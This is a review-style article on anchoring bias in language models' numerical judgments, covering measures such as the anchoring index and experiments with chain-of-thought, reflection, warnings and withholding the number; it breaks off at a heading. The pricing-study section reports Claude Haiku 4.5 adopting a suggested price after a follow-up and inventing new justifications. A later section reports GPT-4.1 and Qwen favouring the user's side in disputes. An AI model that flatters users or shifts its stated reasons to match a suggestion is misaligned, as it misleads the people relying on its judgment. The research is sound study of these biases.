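# Techniques for reducing anchoring in language model numerical judgments

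## What anchoring is and how a reduction is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to move toward a number that came just before it, called the anchor. This can happen even when the anchor has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists first studied anchoring in people, and researchers have since found it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A stray number in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, can shift the model's forecast of a share price or the grade it gives to a piece of writing.

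In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust away from it too little. People can also produce the starting number themselves. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated.

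Attempts to reduce anchoring in models range from rewording the prompt to using a different kind of model. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Reflection instructs it to review and revise an answer it has already given. Reasoning models are trained to produce a long stretch of thinking before they answer, without being prompted to. Researchers measure the length of this thinking in tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. Repeated sampling means running the same prompt many times, because a model's output is partly random and its answers vary. Researchers use it to measure a typical answer, and some also average the samples in the hope of getting a better one.

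### Two test formats

Most trials on models follow one of two designs from psychology. One copies the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which people say whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number and then estimate it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ask a model how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2500, allowing only "Higher" or "Lower" as a reply. In the same conversation, they then repeat the question without the 2500, and the model answers with a number.

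The other design drops the comparison and places an unrelated number before the question. In the same set of synthetic questions, a line such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question such as the weight of a pelican in kilograms. This format goes back to Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), who tested in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* whether a number could shift an estimate when nobody had asked people to consider it as a possible answer. In their first study, students drew a supposedly random slip of paper that always read 1,930. Some of them compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book and then estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. A control group drew no number. Over five studies, Wilson and colleagues found that an uninformative number can shift an estimate if people pay enough attention to it, that forewarning people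 does little to prevent the shift, and that people who know more about the subject shift less.

The evidence for anchoring in humans is weaker when the number just happens to be nearby. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, cites a 2008 study of such incidental anchors and a much larger replication that found no effect. A model that shows a small effect in the unrelated-number format would therefore not be unusual compared with people.

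### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, gave the field its standard measure. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities with no anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other participants, so that "high" and "low" meant the same thing from one question to the next. The anchoring index is the gap between the two groups' answers as a share of the gap between the anchors:

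index = (median answer under high anchor − median answer under low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example with anchors of 100 and 900, median answers of 300 and 620 give an index of 320 ÷ 800 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and copying them exactly would give an index of 1. The wheel of fortune experiment gives 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. According to Huang and colleagues, tests on people usually give an index between 0.4 and 0.6. They count a model as clearly anchored on a question when its index exceeds 0.4 and the two sets of answers differ significantly (p < 0.05). They use the absolute value of the index, so a model can also count as anchored when its answers are lower under the high anchor.

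In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) uses logarithms to compute the index for quantities of very different sizes, so the index compares ratios instead of differences. Jhang sets the anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5. If the true value is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400, a ratio of 2.25. If the model answers 720 after the high anchor and 480 after the low one, the ratio of its answers is 1.5, the square root of 2.25, so the log index is 0.5.

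A simple linear model gives the index a meaning:

estimate = (1 − w) × baseline + w × anchor

The baseline is the answer to the same question with no anchor present, and w is the weight on the anchor. Subtracting the equation for the low anchor from the one for the high anchor cancels the baseline, so the difference between the answers equals w times the difference between the anchors. This makes w the index. In the invented example, w is 0.4, and solving for the baseline gives about 433.

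Real answers may not fit the model. If the measured baseline were 300, the low anchor would have had no effect and the high anchor would have had a weight of 320 ÷ 600, or 0.53, but the index would still be 0.4. The baseline cancels out of the index, so a study that reports only high and low anchors cannot show whether the two had equal weight.

### When following an anchor is an error

An irrelevant anchor, such as a random draw, carries no information about the answer, so any influence it has on a judgment is an error. Some influence from an informative anchor can be reasonable. Wilson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which estate agents' valuations of a house followed its listing price, which the researchers had varied. The agents had some reason to consider the listing price, because sellers do not choose listing prices at random.

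The linear model makes the point precise. Let a model's own baseline and an expert's forecast both be unbiased, with independent errors. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error then puts this weight on the forecast:

w = variance of the baseline's error ÷ (variance of the baseline's error + variance of the forecast's error)

If the two are equally reliable, the best w is 0.5, and an index of 0.4 would mean that the model had given the hint slightly too little weight. A technique that pushed the index to zero would make the model's answers worse. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) uses questions from a forecasting game, with recent prices or another person's prediction as the hints. A shift toward such hints is anchoring by the usual definition, but it is not clearly a fault.

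Jhang separated the two cases by showing models identical numbers under different labels, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. The difference between the two indices measures how much a model considers a number's source. It does not measure accuracy, since every anchor in the experiment differs from the true value by a factor of 1.5, and a model that can recall the right answer is right to ignore the anchor under either label.

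A low index can also mean that the model remembers the true answer, which leaves little room for an anchor to shift its estimate, as with the knowledgeable participants in the 1996 study. With the random-generator label, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95, close to full copying, while the larger gpt-oss-120b had one of about 0.04. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also had a small average index, but Jhang excluded its anchoring results from the formal tests because a screening round had flagged that it already knew the true values.

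### Relative error and the signed score

The unrelated-number format often has only one anchor, so there is no high-low gap to divide. Huang and colleagues instead use relative error, which is the size of the change from the unanchored answer divided by the unanchored answer, averaged over 100 pairs of answers. They count a question as anchored when the average exceeds 0.2 and a paired test gives p < 0.05.

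Relative error counts any difference between answers, including random variation. Suppose a model answers 80 half the time and 120 half the time, and adding an anchor changes nothing. Random pairs of its answers will still differ half the time, by 50% (from 80 to 120) or 33% (from 120 to 80), so the mean relative error will be about 0.21. The significance test guards against mistaking this for anchoring, because the average answer has not moved. But the relative error is still inflated, and a technique could lower it just by making the answers more consistent. Relative error also ignores direction. If the slot machine's 114 moved the estimate of a pelican's weight from 8 kilograms to 6, the relative error would be 0.25, even though the estimate moved away from the anchor.

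Repeating a question reduces the noise only for that question. Lou and Sun asked each question 30 times, and in 78 of 108 control runs GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number every time, so further repeats would have added almost nothing in those runs. Showing that an effect is general depends on testing different questions, and most trials of a technique in this literature use between one and a few dozen.

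Some tests replace the free estimate with a choice from numbered options. The benchmark of Malberg and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, has a control prompt that asks for an estimate on an 11-point percentage scale and a treatment prompt that first asks the model to compare the quantity with a given value. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores such pairs as

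s = k × (mean option under treatment − mean option under control) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, set for each item so that a positive s is a move in the direction psychologists expect of people. If the average choice rises from option 5 to option 7 of 11 and k is +1, s is 0.2. A negative score marks a move the other way. Unlike relative error, this signed score keeps direction, at least until a researcher averages its absolute size. But it does not divide by the distance to the anchor, so a signed score of 0.2 and an anchoring index of 0.2 are different quantities.

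Scores of individual susceptibility to anchoring have been unreliable in human research. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, pooled 41 studies with 9,825 participants and computed four kinds of score. The average correlation between a person's scores on different questions was about 0.13, so a person's susceptibility on one question poorly predicts their susceptibility on another. Although this evidence comes from people, it is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of models based on five or ten questions.

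### Total effect, slope and the baseline

Two further measures, the total effect and the slope, can give conflicting results for the same technique. The total effect is the average answer with an anchor minus the average answer without one. The slope is how much the answer changes for each unit change in the anchor. With two anchors, the slope of the average answers is the anchoring index computed on means.

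Imagine a model that grades an essay from 0 to 5, sometimes with an earlier grade in the prompt.

| Earlier grade in the prompt | Grade, plain prompt | Grade, with a technique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Slope | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total effect | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The technique has removed the slope entirely, so the model's score for the essay no longer depends on which earlier grade the prompt contains. But including any earlier grade still lowers the score by 0.6 points, as it did before.

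Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-4.1 on one summarization task (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). When they added a warning to disregard earlier scores, the slope fell from 0.267 to −0.007, while the total effect went from −0.429 to −0.457.

Their figures also show why each technique needs its own unanchored baseline. When GPT-4.1 saw an earlier score, the warning raised its average grade from 3.817 to 4.043. The remaining shift would appear to be −0.20, less than half the original, if it were measured against the plain prompt's unanchored average of 4.245. But the warning also raised the unanchored average, to 4.500, so the earlier score still lowered grades by about as much as before. A chain-of-thought instruction raised the unanchored average too, to 4.458.

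The total effect can also hide anchoring. In the earlier example, with anchors of 100 and 900, answers of 300 and 620, and a baseline of 433, the average anchored answer is 460. The total effect over both anchors is only 27 because the upward and downward pulls nearly cancel. A study with anchors on both sides of the baseline therefore needs the index or a separate total effect for each anchor. The total effect is most important when all the anchors are on one side, as in the grading experiment.

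A total effect also includes the effects of any other text added with the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues added the score along with an attempt count and a note that the work was a revision, and either of these could lower a grade without any anchoring. They also tested the revision note alone, but they point out that isolating the effect of the score would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place.

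Even when measured against a good baseline, a model can shift little and still judge poorly. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models' counts of the errors in a passage with and without a suggested count in the prompt. Two Gemini models scored at most 0.187 on its anchoring sensitivity index, against 1.928 for GPT-5.4 under a misleadingly low count. But the Gemini models kept undercounting the errors when the prompt supplied a count, so their low scores are not clear evidence of resistance to the anchor.

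## Step-by-step reasoning, ignoring and reflection tested side by side

Adding a sentence or two to the prompt is the easiest way to try to reduce anchoring. In an early trial, published in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* in 2024, Nguyen tested a chain-of-thought instruction and an "ignore previous" instruction on five finance questions. According to a paper by Lou and Sun, neither instruction reduced anchoring consistently across the models.

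This result is hard to interpret because it comes from only five questions. If a strategy works for one model and fails for another, the models may really differ, or the strategy may just have suited some of the questions. Lou and Sun's own experiment is larger, with 62 forecasting questions and four strategies. They posted it in December 2024 and the *Journal of Computational Social Science* published it in 2026, but the models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) are now old.

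### The forecasting questions

The questions come from an experiment on people, *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019). Yasseri and Reher wrote them for Play the Future, a mobile game in which players predict things like share prices, temperatures and the number of views a music video will get. Over about a month in 2018, 549 players made roughly 13,000 predictions without knowing they were in an experiment.

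Every player saw the same opening hint, usually last week's value. Players could also spend a "key" to unlock an extra hint, which was a high number for some players and a low one for others. In 42 of the questions, the extra hint was a fact, such as the highest or lowest price of Tesla shares on a day the week before. In 12 others, it was a prediction by the game's staff. The remaining eight had an irrelevant opening hint, to check that players were not just copying whatever they saw.

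The average anchoring index across the questions was 0.61, and the staff predictions shifted players' answers more than the facts did. These predictions are the "expert" hints that Lou and Sun later used to test their four strategies. Four of the questions looked like this:

| Question | Opening hint | Low and high predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express closing share price | $100.73 | $99.23, $102.23 | $97.14 |
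| Temperature in London at 1 pm | 16°C | 20°C, 24°C | 23°C |
| Likes on an Instagram post by Sotheby's (no. 12) | 3,078 | 2,228, 3,928 | 3,110 |
| Times the letter "a" appears in a tweet by Royal Ascot (no. 16) | 6 | 10, 14 | 5 |

Yasseri and Reher made up all but one of the 24 high and low "expert" hints. The exception, the number of people on stage at an Apple event the year before, was a fact. In eight of the 12 questions, the high and low hints are equally far above and below the opening hint. In the other four, both are above it, one twice as far away as the other. Eleven of the 24 hints were closer to the outcome than the opening hint was, 12 were further away, and one was equally close. A player who followed the "expert" instead of last week's value would therefore have done about as well as by tossing a coin, but neither the players nor the models could have known this.

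### Four strategies on 12 questions

Lou and Sun tested four strategies with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the 12 questions with expert predictions: chain-of-thought prompting, reflection, a prompt to ignore the hint, and a "principles first" prompt, which had the model begin with the general principles relevant to the question. They ran each question 30 times per condition and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.8.

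The ignore prompt also included a request for principles first, so the fairest comparison is with the principles prompt, not the plain one.

The table below gives the anchoring index averaged over the 12 questions. The averages are calculated from Lou and Sun's results for the individual questions, and the table is not from their paper.

| Strategy | GPT-4o, mean index | GPT-4, mean index |
|---|---|---|
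| None | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Ignore the hint (with principles first) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Reflection | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Reflection lowered GPT-4's index from 0.88 to 0.87, the only decrease from any of the four strategies. All four raised GPT-4o's index compared with the plain prompt. The index was 0.03 higher with the ignore prompt than with the principles prompt for GPT-4o, but 0.03 lower for GPT-4, so telling the models to ignore the hint made no consistent difference.

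These indices are higher than the human players' 0.61, but that does not show the models were more anchored than people. The human figure covers all the questions, and the players moved further toward staff predictions than toward facts. The players had also chosen to spend a key on the hint, which may have made them take it more seriously.

The results vary widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On question 12, about the Instagram post, the ignore prompt cut the gap between GPT-4o's answers from 575 likes to 268. The hints were 1,700 likes apart, so the index fell from 0.34 to 0.16. This question alone would suggest that the instruction halves anchoring. On question 16, about the letter "a", all four strategies widened GPT-4o's gap. Over the 11 questions other than question 12, GPT-4o's average index rises from about 0.82 with the plain prompt to about 0.95 with the ignore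 prompt.

With only 12 questions, small differences in the table mean little. The hints for no. 16 are only four letters apart, so widening the gap between the answers by one letter raises that question's index by 0.25 and the overall average by 0.02. Two letters would be enough to account for the largest change in GPT-4's column, from 0.88 to 0.92. The table is good evidence that none of the strategies greatly reduced anchoring on these questions, but weak evidence that any of them made it worse, even for GPT-4o, where the changes are larger.

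An average index also weights all questions equally. The two predictions for American Express differ by 3% of the share price, so a model that copied them would still give nearly the same answer both times. The predictions for the Instagram post differ by more than half of the opening hint. A strategy that worked only where the hints were far apart could be useful in practice but barely change the average.

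### What the peer reviewers objected to

In May 2025, in one of several reviews of the paper published that year on the open-review platform Qeios, Aksoy (2025) points out that Lou and Sun ran dozens of significance tests without correcting for their number, which makes false positives more likely. This casts more doubt on individual improvements than on the overall result. Four strategies, two models and 12 questions give 96 comparisons with the plain prompt, and some of them will show a smaller gap by chance. The improvement on question 12 could be one of these.

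Aksoy also objects that Lou and Sun do not justify the temperature of 0.8, which could add noise to the answers. Averaging 30 runs removes much of that noise, but Lou and Sun did not test whether the strategies would work better at another temperature.

A more basic criticism is that the paper gives little reason to expect reasoning prompts to help. Writing out the steps might reduce anchoring if it came from answering too hastily. But if a model treats the hint as a fact about the problem, its written reasoning can start from the hint and end near it. In an otherwise favourable review of the paper, Tăbușcă (2025) asks for an analysis of why the strategies failed, which the size of the gaps alone cannot explain.

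Aksoy and O'Sullivan (2025), in a review of the paper from June, note that the test is narrow, with one set of questions and few models. All the models were OpenAI's, and the questions were unusual in that nobody could have known the answers. A model cannot know how many times a future tweet will use the letter "a", so it has little to go on except the hints. The strategies might work better on questions whose answers a model could work out or remember.

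### Whether the models should have followed the hint

The main objection to counting these results as failures is that an expert's forecast is an informative anchor. The LessWrong discussion *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* argues that even a hint meant to carry no information may carry some. Its author once added a clarification to a homework sheet on finding the minima of functions. Some students took it to mean that at least one of the functions had no unique minimum, and thought they had made a mistake when they could not find such a function. The clarification did not say that one existed, but it gave the students good reason to expect one.

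This objection justifies some shift toward the hint, but perhaps not as much as Lou and Sun found. If the two estimates are independent and unbiased, a weight of 0.88 on the forecast is best only when the error variance of the model's own estimate is about seven times that of the forecast. A weight of 0.78 requires a ratio of about 3.5. Such ratios are believable for a video's views if the expert knows about a promotion that the model does not. They are hard to believe for next week's American Express share price, because last week's price is a good guide and few people can improve on it by much.

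The objection mostly does not apply to the ignore prompt. A person may want an independent estimate from the model to compare with the expert's. A model told to disregard the forecast should give the same answers whether the forecast was high or low, so the index should be near 0 however good the forecast is. It was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for GPT-4, which means both models failed to follow the instruction.

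The other three strategies are harder to judge. None of them told the model that the forecast was unreliable or unwanted, so a model could reason carefully, decide that the expert knew best, and give the expert's number. A high index after chain-of-thought prompting therefore shows that the answer still depended on the hint, but not that the reasoning was bad. Lou and Sun concluded that a model needs hints from several angles, and also tested prompts that contained both predictions.

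### A follow-up question that repeats the number

Lou and Sun gave the model the hint before it answered, so any reflection began from an answer that the hint had already influenced. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested the opposite order, asking a model for a price before telling it what someone else had suggested.

Each model had to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The prompt told the model it was a senior pricing strategist and gave it the production cost ($12 a shirt), the target profit margin and the prices of competing brands. With no suggested price, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a median of $65 over 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini a median of $58. Cohen and Hage-Youssef then added a suggested price, from $10 to $1,000, and attributed it to one of seven sources, including an intern, a manager,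 the consulting firm McKinsey and another language model. The study produced more than 350,000 recommendations.

In one version, the original prompt included the suggestion. In the other, the model first gave its own price. The next message included the question "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" along with the suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt the suggested price, up to four more messages repeated the suggestion.

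The prompt also told the model to work through its reasoning carefully, so the version with the suggestion first also tests anchoring under a chain-of-thought instruction. Between suggestions about 20% below and 20% above each model's usual price, the average recommendations give an anchoring index of about 0.45 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Every version included the reasoning instruction, so we can't tell whether it helped, but a good deal of anchoring remained in these two models, which are much newer than GPT-4o.

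Both models gave less weight to prices that made no sense for the product, such as one below the cost of making it. With suggestions of $10 and $160, the index fell to 0.04 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The follow-up had a much larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that exactly matched the suggested price, averaged over the seven sources. Where it lists two prices, the first is for Claude Haiku 4.5.

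| Suggested price | Claude: in the prompt | Claude: after one follow-up | Claude: after up to five | GPT: in the prompt | GPT: after one follow-up | GPT: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $30 / $26 | 2.9 | 83.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 4.9 | 25.9 | 68.9 |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 68.1 |
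| $100 / $90 | 0.1 | 63.6 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| $160 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the $52 suggestion in fewer than a quarter of runs when it was in the original prompt, but almost every time after one follow-up. The model also stopped distinguishing between sources. In the original prompt, a $52 suggestion from McKinsey lowered its average price by $7.92, while the same suggestion from an intern lowered it by only $2.66. After a follow-up, the model adopted McKinsey's price in 100% of conversations and the intern's in 99%.

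The model also changed its reasons. In one conversation it recommended launching a shirt at $48, which it called a competitive price for a premium basic. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and argued that the fabric, certification and guarantee put the shirt in the luxury category, though the product had not changed. Someone who read only the final answer would see a detailed argument for $160 and wouldn't know that the model had just argued for $48.

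GPT-5.4 Mini was more cautious and continued to distinguish between sources. After one follow-up, it adopted a $47 suggestion in 63% of conversations when the suggestion came from McKinsey and in 4% when it came from an intern. This is closer to how someone might treat an informative anchor, although a well-known source can still suggest a bad price.

When the suggested price was in the original prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini often stopped just short of it, so counting only exact matches understates how much its recommendations moved. With a $70 suggestion, only 7% of its recommendations were exactly $70, but 85% were within $2 of it.

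Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that suggesting a price in the follow-up moved both models more than suggesting it in the original prompt. Their figures contradict this for GPT-5.4 Mini at the lowest suggested prices. A $26 suggestion lowered its average recommendation by $8.30 in the original prompt but by only about $0.20 in the follow-up. A $10 suggestion lowered it by $5.26 in the original prompt and by practically nothing in the follow-up. Giving its own price first seems to have protected GPT-5.4 Mini from very low suggestions. It did the opposite for Claude Haiku 4.5 at $30, where the average reduction grew from $4.35 in the original prompt to about $29 in the follow-up.

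All of these results are about one T-shirt, and the same pattern might not hold for a car or a medical estimate. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also left a third model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, out of the main analysis. They found its answers unreliable, and it showed little or no systematic response to the suggested prices. The strong effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore not appear in every model.

The follow-up is also more than a neutral request to reflect, because it repeats a specific price and says who suggested it. No version only asked "Are you sure?", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being questioned from the effect of the number. A model might change its price because it treats the question as a sign of an error, because the number anchors it, or because it treats the message as a polite instruction to use that number.

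Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about asking a model to reconsider while an anchor is in view. Reflection can help only if the model checks its answer against something better than the anchor, such as the costs and competitors' prices in the T-shirt prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had that information and used it to defend the new price. In Lou and Sun's test, reflection left the index almost unchanged. A fair test of reflection would need to collect first answers both with and without an anchor, then ask the model to check its work in a follow-up that mentions no number.

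## Telling a model to disregard a number, and withholding it

GPT-4 and GPT-4o kept following a forecast after Lou and Sun told them to ignore it. People have the same difficulty. Wilson and colleagues found that forewarning did little to protect their participants, and they suggest that to correct a biased estimate, people must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to adjust it. A warning makes people aware of the bias but not of its size. Someone who knows that the wheel of fortune raised their estimate of African countries in the United Nations still doesn't know how many points to subtract.

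*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* argues that people adjust with effort from numbers they come up with themselves, but that numbers from other people affect them differently. A number in a prompt usually comes from someone other than the model.

With a model, researchers can find out how large the correction should have been by asking the same question without the number. If a warning to disregard the number works, the model should give the same answer as it does without the number.

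### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues made this comparison for models that grade text. A company might have a model grade a draft, send the draft back for revision and then grade the result with the first grade still in the prompt. The researchers had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The anchored prompts called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark and never changed the text, so the score carried no information about the text's quality. The prompt did not tell the models this.

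Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the added block. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest of any model. Llama 3.1 8B's grades hardly changed. The block also reduced the share of passing grades by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Leaving the block out avoids all of this, because the prompt is then identical to the unanchored one. To test whether an instruction could work as well, the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade a single summary at temperature 0 with three different prompts. For each prompt they made 100 calls with no earlier score and 100 with each of four earlier scores (1, 2, 3 and 3.9). The chain-of-thought instruction told the model to evaluate each grading criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. The warning told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes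 about revision.

| Prompt | Grade, no earlier score | Grade, earlier score shown | Total effect | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Chain-of-thought, in which GPT-4.1 went through the criteria one by one, increased the total effect by almost half. On average, it raised the grade when the prompt contained no earlier score, but the anchored grades stayed at about 3.82.

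The steeper slope means the grade also depended more on the earlier score the model saw. A straight line fitted to the plain prompt's results gives a grade of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1 and about 4.2 after a 3.9. With chain-of-thought, the same calculation gives about 3.1 and 4.5. The model analysed the same summary each time, so its written analysis did not stop the random score from affecting the grade.

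The warning raised the grade about as much without an earlier score as with one. This may be because it also instructs the model to evaluate the answer solely on the grading criteria, which could change a grade even when there is no earlier score to disregard.

The difference in total effect between the warning and the plain prompt is small enough to be chance, while the increase from chain-of-thought is well outside the variation between calls. The warning used 6% more tokens than the plain prompt, compared with 18% more for chain-of-thought. All these figures come from one summary and one model from 2025, so they show that the instructions can fail but not how often.

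### A wrong label instead of a score

The warning worked much better on a second task. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 examples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Each had a human label of compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

For the 219 correct cases, the researchers presented a wrong label to GPT-4.1 as the earlier verdict. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers.

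| Prompt | Correct, no earlier label | Correct, wrong label shown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 167 | 150 | −7.76 points |
| Chain-of-thought | 149 | 137 | −5.48 points |
| Warning | 163 | 163 | 0.00 points |

With the warning, the estimated loss was zero. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.02 points to a gain of 4.58, so a small loss is still possible, but the improvement over the plain prompt is statistically clear. Chain-of-thought prompting also had a smaller loss than the plain prompt, but that difference could be due to chance, and chain-of-thought produced the fewest correct answers with or without the wrong label.

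The plain prompt with no label produced 167 correct answers, slightly more than the 163 with the warning. Withholding the label therefore worked at least as well as the best instruction, and it needed no extra text.

The warning was less effective on the 222 cases that the old classifier had got wrong. Here the researchers tested GPT-4.1 with and without the classifier's own mistaken label. With the plain prompt, the model corrected 48 of the mistakes without the label and 25 with it, a drop of 23. With the warning, it corrected 66 without the label and 50 with it, a drop of 16. With chain-of-thought, it corrected 82 without the label and 50 with it, a drop of 32.

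### Why warnings do better on other biases

Two other studies found warnings more effective, but neither tested anchoring. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose the better of two answers. In one test, one prompt claimed that most people preferred the first answer, and another claimed that most preferred the second. GPT-3.5 followed the supposed majority both times in 52.4% of pairs. Telling it to be aware of the bandwagon effect, the tendency to go along with a majority, reduced this to 26.0%. For GPT-4, the same warning reduced it from 21.4% to 14.2%.

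The reminder did better on this test than asking the models for their reasons, which gave 36.8% and 16.5%. But it did not significantly change how much either model favored an answer because of its place in the list. Sumita and colleagues also point out that the reminder has to name the bias, so the person writing the prompt must know which one to expect.

Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues reported a larger improvement in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026. They added a misleading sentence to 937 yes/no questions, such as "I think the answer is X" or a claim that everyone else had said X, where X was always wrong. A reasoning model, QwQ, then wrote a warning for each question that explained the bias and encouraged critical reflection. With the warnings, average accuracy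 rose for all five models tested. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better with the misleading sentence and the warning than on the original questions.

That last result suggests the warnings did more than cancel the bias. When the hints on yes/no questions are always wrong, a model can answer every question correctly by rejecting the hint, without working anything out. The comparison also does not show how much the warnings would have helped on questions with no misleading sentence. As with GPT-4.1's grades, an instruction can change answers even when there is no bias to correct.

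The type of answer required may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. To correct a yes/no answer, a model only needs the direction of the hint's bias. Rejecting a wrong label on the compliance task leaves two others, one of which is right. But a model that rejects an earlier score of 2 still has the rest of the scale to choose from, and the warning doesn't indicate how far to move. Wilson and colleagues described people having the same problem with the size of a correction. The explanation fits the results, though none of these studies tested it.

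*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the effect of awareness on numerical estimates more directly, by giving gpt-oss-120b estimation questions with and without a label naming the anchoring experiment. On invented quantities, the median anchoring index was between 0.90 and 1.01, and the label raised it slightly if anything. On facts the model already knew, the index was 0 with or without the label. This is only limited evidence against warnings, because the label did not tell the model to resist the anchor. The anchor was also the only information available about an invented quantity, so answering with it may have been reasonable.

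### Asking a model to answer as if it did not know

The most detailed comparison between telling a model to ignore information and withholding it concerns race, gender and users' opinions, not numerical anchors. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 65 decisions, each about a person, to Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. One example was whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also wrote a blinded version of each decision that mentioned neither.

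They measured answers in logits, a scale based on the odds of "yes" against "no". A change of 1.34 logits would raise a model's chance of answering "yes" from 50% to 79%. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer, so a successful instruction would bring the figure close to 0.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
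| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave when they had not seen the information. Asking the models what they would have decided without the information worked worst, leaving their answers more than twice as far from the blinded ones as giving no instruction did. Even providing a redacted copy of the text did not help while the original was still in the conversation.

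The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. With the redacted copy, race and gender no longer significantly predicted the answers. This resembles the effect of the warning on GPT-4.1's grades, which no longer depended on which earlier score the prompt contained but still depended on whether it contained one.

Some of the distance from the blinded decisions may come from the wording of the instructions rather than a failure to set the information aside. For example, Qwen answered "yes" more often with each of the three simple instructions than with the blinded prompts. Either way, the instructions did not reproduce the blinded decisions.

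Instructions can also make a model overcorrect. In a second experiment, Christian and Mazor described 60 disputes, such as an argument between roommates about washing up, and told the model which side was the user's. With no instruction, GPT-4.1 favoured a position by 9.34 logits more when it belonged to the user than when it belonged to the other side. When the model was told not to be biased in the user's favour, the difference was −5.94, a clear bias against the user. Qwen remained strongly biased toward the user under every instruction.

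### Answering from a redacted prompt

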